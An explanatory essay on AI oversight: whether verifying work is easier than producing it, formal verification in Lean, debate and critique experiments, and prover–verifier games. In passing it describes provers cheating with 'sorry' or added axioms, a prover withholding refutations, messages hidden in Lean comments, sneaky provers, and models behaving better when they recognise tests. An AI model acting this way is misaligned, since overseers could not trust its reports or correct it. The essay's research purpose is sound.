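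Jan Leike, who studies how to make AI systems act as people intend (alignment research), has made the best-known case that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can choose a phone without knowing how to build one. Programmers miss many bugs, but they can quickly confirm one if someone names the faulty line and an input that triggers the failure. He accepted some exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he made the claim only for "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

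John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition comes from the class NP and is circular, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts. Writing one is easy, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

One commenter replied that an overseer doesn't have to accept every program. If the producer submits a program that halts only if arithmetic is inconsistent, the overseer can ask for a simpler one. Many websites already do something similar by making users write in Markdown, a simple formatting language, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. Another commenter pointed out that in complexity theory, verifying means checking a proof, and the producer in Wentworth's example supplies none.

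Restricting the output in this way can make checking easy again, but the overseer has to give up any good work that doesn't fit the restriction. That loss is small for website comments but could be large in research, where the most valuable result may be one the overseer can't yet follow.

A third commenter argued that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking need not be harder than generating, because the checker can ignore the submitted proof and run the generator's algorithm. This is correct, but it doesn't help an overseer who is weaker than the generator and can't run that algorithm.

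In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to their different views on how easy it is to check work in general. Wentworth doubts Christiano's view that checking is usually easy, but writes that if Christiano is right, people can delegate work successfully in a very general sense.

### Finding a flaw and ruling out all flaws

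In the discussion of his post, Wentworth explained that checking becomes hard when the checker has to work for every possible input, especially if an adversary chooses the input. The same difficulty separates two claims about a program that takes two 64-bit numbers:

- There is an input x on which the program fails.
- For every input x, the program doesn't fail.

Anyone who knows the right x can prove that the program has a flaw, and a reviewer can confirm it by running the program once on x. The claim that the program has no flaw covers 2^128 inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

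Leike's bug example concerns the first claim, but an overseer deciding whether to use the program needs the second. Wentworth similarly argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

The first commenter answered that almost nobody would dare to write a paper under that rule either. On this view, delegating to AI systems requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single failure can do. If an auditor notices each fraudulent invoice with probability 10%, a supplier who submits 20 of them gets caught at least once with probability 88%, which is a fair deterrent. But a 10% chance of detection would be nearly useless against a single hidden flaw that lets an attacker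 shut down a power grid.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes AI progress as gradual enough for researchers to iterate instead of having to get alignment right on the first try. If progress stays gradual and most failures are recoverable, an overseer who misses some failures can still learn from the ones they catch.

The commenter also proposed using AI systems to find the flaws. Another participant objected that this isn't enough. People can fix each problem an assistant reports and ask again, but they also need to know when the remaining work is safe. When the assistant finds nothing, they have to trust that it would have found a flaw if there were one.

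There was also some disagreement about whether a flaw is always easy to confirm once someone points it out. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples, so the lack of known ones is weak evidence. The commenter suggested looking at software, where a person who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system. The commenter also looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with an explanation. This supports Leike's claim about confirming bugs, but only for short programs written by people. It doesn't show how often a reviewer would find the tricks without help.

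Leike proposes building up the ability to judge in levels. At level one, people can judge the work reliably alone. At level two, they need an assistant, which developers have trained only on level-one tasks. A program too large for anyone to review might be at level two if a person could confirm each possible bug. For alignment research, level two would contain work that has no flaws people could confirm if someone pointed them out. At level three, people need another assistant to judge the first assistant's criticism.

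Leike thinks level two alone would take alignment research a long way, but he acknowledges that at higher levels it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. A system might also recognise when a task is too hard for its overseers to judge, and then act without constraint.

### Verified software

Formal verification can establish that a program has no flaws of a specified kind. The developer writes a specification, a formal description of what the program must do, and proves in a proof assistant that the program meets it on every input. A finite proof can cover every input even when there are 2^128 of them. As in mathematics, the producer has to supply the proof, so checking it still takes little computation.

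AI systems became much better at formally verifying code in 2026. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5 without further training. The model can hand parts of a proof to copies of itself, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. EasyProver proved or refuted all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of Lean programming problems, and 597 of 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects.

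Because these tests had become too easy, the researchers built a harder one from programming puzzles. An AI agent solved the puzzles in Rust, and a translator called Aeneas turned the solutions into Lean. A second agent wrote formal claims about each program. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled claims within 30 minutes each.

Proving a real program correct means dealing with details that don't arise in the underlying mathematics. For example, a program might compute the average of two unsigned 32-bit numbers as (a + b)/2. The largest such number is 4,294,967,295, so adding two large ones can overflow and make the program fail, even though their average would fit. A proof has to show that this can't happen, or the specification has to exclude such inputs.

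The proofs are also about the Lean version of each program, while a user would run the Rust version. Ganguly and colleagues compared the two versions on test inputs and kept the 2,045 programs, out of 2,356 puzzles attempted, that passed every stage. This is good evidence that the translations are accurate, but the comparison covers only the inputs they tried. They also limited the test to single functions on simple data, without features such as hash tables, so the programs are still far from typical commercial ones.

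The prover could also cheat by weakening the claim, leaving `sorry` in the proof, or adding an axiom. Ganguly and colleagues prevented this by locking each claim before giving it to the prover and using Comparator to check the finished file. These measures support the premise that the producer can't influence the check, but they don't help if the claim itself is wrong.

Formal specifications of software are often wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks with human-written Lean specifications. Three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, attempted the tasks and reported anything that looked wrong. The audit found 80 faulty specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

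The invented specifications below show two kinds of mistake. The task is to write a function f that returns the largest number in any non-empty list.

```lean
def tooWeak (f : List Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ f xs

def impossible (f : List Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, xs ≠ [] ∧ f xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ f xs

def intended (f : List Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, xs ≠ [] → f xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ f xs
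```

The specification `tooWeak` requires only that no number in the list be larger than the result. A function that adds up the list meets this requirement, because a sum of natural numbers is at least as large as each number in it. A user could have a valid proof that the program meets its specification and still get 3 for the list [1, 2].

The specification `impossible` has "and" where `intended` has "if … then". It requires every list to be non-empty, so no function can meet it. Fifteen of the faulty specifications in CLEVER had this mistake.

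Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. The agent that used Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty ones, and the other two agents did so for 33 and 24. As a further safeguard, CLEVER requires the AI system to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the official one. This can also fail, because any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent. The Opus agent proved two equivalences of this kind.

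Some disagreements came from ambiguity rather than mistakes. The English descriptions of 13 tasks had more than one reasonable meaning, often because they didn't cover unusual inputs. Asked to write out the possible readings of 105 tasks, the Opus agent produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched the official one. An overseer who hasn't decided what should happen in these ambiguous cases can't fully say what is wanted, in Lean or in English.

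The audit also supports Leike's principle. CLEVER's creators had missed 80 errors but could confirm each one when someone pointed it out. Sosso and colleagues estimate that checks during writing could have caught many of these errors, since 48 involved common mistakes in Lean. However, CLEVER's functions and their descriptions were short. For a large program, writing an accurate specification can take as much work as writing the program.

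### Guarantees about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system will stay within the specification, or will violate it with at most a stated probability.

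A delivery robot might have to stop within half a metre when a person steps in front of it. At speed v and braking deceleration a, its stopping distance is v²/(2a). If the world model gives a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a proof can show that 2 metres per second is a safe speed, since the stopping distance is exactly 0.5 metres. But if the floor is wet and the true deceleration is 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and hits the person, even though every step of the proof is valid.

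Andrew Dickson raises this problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof gives a strong guarantee about symbols, but its guarantee about the world is only as good as the model that connects the two. For the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, a useful model would have to predict what happens in living bodies, which are too complex to model accurately. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions it needs.

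Supporters can reply that a guarantee can rest on a cautious model rather than an exact one. If the robot's designers assume that the deceleration could be as low as 1 metre per second squared, they can prove that the robot is safe at 1 metre per second on any floor that allows at least that deceleration. Engineers already treat many machines this way. The robot has to move more slowly, and the designers still have to anticipate conditions such as wet floors. The approach seems promising for systems with a narrow task and well-understood physics. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a mathematical model of what its words will cause them to do.

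A check can also leave out something important because nobody thought to include it. Sitting on a chair is a good way to test whether it will hold a person, but not whether its varnish contains toxic chemicals. The robot's specification doesn't cover noise, fire or what its camera records. Adding these would broaden the guarantee, but no proof can show that the list of requirements is complete.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic doubts that explicitly written software, which is easier to verify, will match machine learning at the tasks it does best. He still considers verification an important part of AI safety, but warns against claiming too much for it.

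### Critiques and debate

For work without a formal specification, researchers have tried using AI systems to make judging easier. The simplest method is to have a model write critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries and showed these critiques to human evaluators. In Leike's account of the experiment, the critiques helped people find more flaws, whether the summary came from an AI system, from a person, or from a person who had deliberately planted a subtle error.

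Planting errors lets researchers test an oversight method on realistic work even if nobody could otherwise tell good answers from bad. They take an ordinary answer, introduce a flaw, and test whether people find it more often with an assistant's help. A listener at Leike's talk pointed out that the assistant might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself. Leike agreed that this is hard to rule out.

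The method assumes that the critic can find the flaws and will report them, and that the person can tell real flaws from invented ones. Each of these assumptions can fail. Critics sometimes make up problems, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models can detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether critics will keep up as models improve.

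*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. For example, suppose a system claims that a chess move forces checkmate within ten turns. The judge can't examine every line of play, but can watch a single ten-turn game in which a second system chooses the opponent's replies. If the claim is false, some sequence of replies refutes it, and a good enough opponent will find one. Debate therefore lets the judge check only the replies that the opponent thinks are most damaging, instead of every possible reply.

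In Irving and colleagues' idealised version of debate, a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers to problems in NP, which complexity theorists believe is a much smaller class. The result requires both debaters to play perfectly and the judge to recognise who has won at the end.

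Real arguments may not meet these conditions. A dishonest debater could present a thousand-step argument with one wrong step that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to show why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have designed forms of debate that reduce this danger under certain assumptions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), such guarantees give the human judge a different role from that of an ordinary user, who usually only decides whether to accept one model's answer.

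That everyday situation resembles consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and a judge questions it. Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate. In several experiments, judges were less accurate with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An overseer who relies on the producer's explanation therefore lets the producer directly influence the check.

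### What recent debate experiments found

Many of debate's early successes came from tests in which only the debaters could read a passage, so a debater could help the judge just by quoting it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, because an exact check could later show whether each answer was right.

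One model proposed an answer, and a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this setup with consultancy. They scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averaged the two scores, so that a judge that approved everything would do badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
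|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

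Debate helped clearly in three of the five cases, although the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, because it is almost the same in the first two rows and only the first judge improved. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken.

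Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful cases, debate reduced the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Later rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique was about as good as a full debate and took less computation. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers don't claim that the result extends to tasks without an exact check.

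Some judges may do better when AI consultants try to reach agreement than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two AI consultants work through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A judge who can't follow an argument between experts may find a shared conclusion easier to check. But two consultants with the same blind spot could agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would see no sign of disagreement.

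Most of these experiments used weak AI models in place of human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) casts doubt on that substitution. It describes an experiment that kept the debater the same and varied the kind of judge. The researchers measured each judge's beliefs about the topic before the debate, so they could tell whether the debate had changed a mistaken view. If the finding in the title holds more widely, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people.

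Oversight also has to keep working as the stronger system improves. Engels and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four kinds of contest between overseers and the systems they oversee. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but all four succeeded less often as that difference grew.

### Training a system to be easy to check

Critiques and debate help the judge assess existing work, while a prover–verifier game trains the producer to write work that is easier to judge. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used such a game on grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned from labelled examples to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A stronger model earned rewards for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions when it played the helpful prover, and wrong solutions when it played the sneaky prover.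 The verifier then trained on solutions from both roles, and the game repeated.

As the helpful prover was trained, people with limited time became better at judging its solutions. But a model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems. An overseer might accept fewer correct solutions in exchange for ones that people can judge more reliably.

The method assumes that work a small model can check will also be easy for people to check, and the experiment supports this for simple mathematics. The method also needs correct answers during training. For tasks where nobody has them, developers would have to hope that a system trained to write clearly about mathematics would also write clearly about those tasks, and that this would make its mistakes easier to see rather than more persuasive.

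In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that by January 2026 his team hadn't made much progress on such tasks, which he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had marked examples don't benefit much from reasoning. Leike also wrote that alignment research is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce.

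### Trusting the proof and trusting the prover

A user can rely on a proof that Lean has accepted even if the system that wrote it is trying to deceive people, because the kernel checks only the proof term, regardless of where it came from. An honest system and a deceptive one could submit identical files, so an accepted proof is no evidence of the prover's aims.

Lean also can't detect proofs that a system withholds. Suppose a prover can refute a conjecture that a company's new encryption depends on, but returns no proof. The user can't distinguish this from a failure to find one. Even if the user can trust every theorem the system proves, they can still be misled by which ones it submits.

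A file that Lean accepts can contain things Lean doesn't check. One commenter on Wentworth's post asked how anyone could verify that a plan has no hidden message in it. A Lean file could carry such a message in its comments or lemma names. A cautious user could delete the file after checking it and keep only the fact that the theorem holds. That would remove the message, but also any explanation a mathematician might have learned from.

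A system's actions outside the proof matter more. Modern provers can run commands, search files and start other agents. A valid proof doesn't show that the system did nothing harmful while producing it, so developers have to restrict or check those actions separately. Hatfield-Dodds makes the related point that someone will turn an AI system designed only to answer questions into an agent, by repeatedly asking it which command to run next and running its answers.

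Developers mostly study a system's behaviour to learn about its aims. Leike describes automated auditing at Anthropic, in which one AI model puts another in tempting situations, such as a threat to shut it down, and a third judges how it responds. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available. It can reveal bad behaviour in the situations the auditor tries, but can't rule it out in others. A model that recognises the test may also behave better during it. Anthropic found some of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that had caused much of it. Afterwards the model was less aware of being tested and behaved better, which is some evidence that its good results didn't depend on recognising the test.

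Leike argues that people don't need to oversee a vastly superhuman system directly. They need a system that they have reason to trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research, which could then work on the harder problem. People could still read its work, and they can measure progress in many parts of the field. A commenter on his post replied that research depends on small judgments throughout, such as what to plot or which result looks interesting. If copies of one model make all these judgments, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and there may be no independent group to notice. Leike suggests having models replicate important results many times, but this might not catch such mistakes, since the language-model judges in the previous section shared many of their errors.
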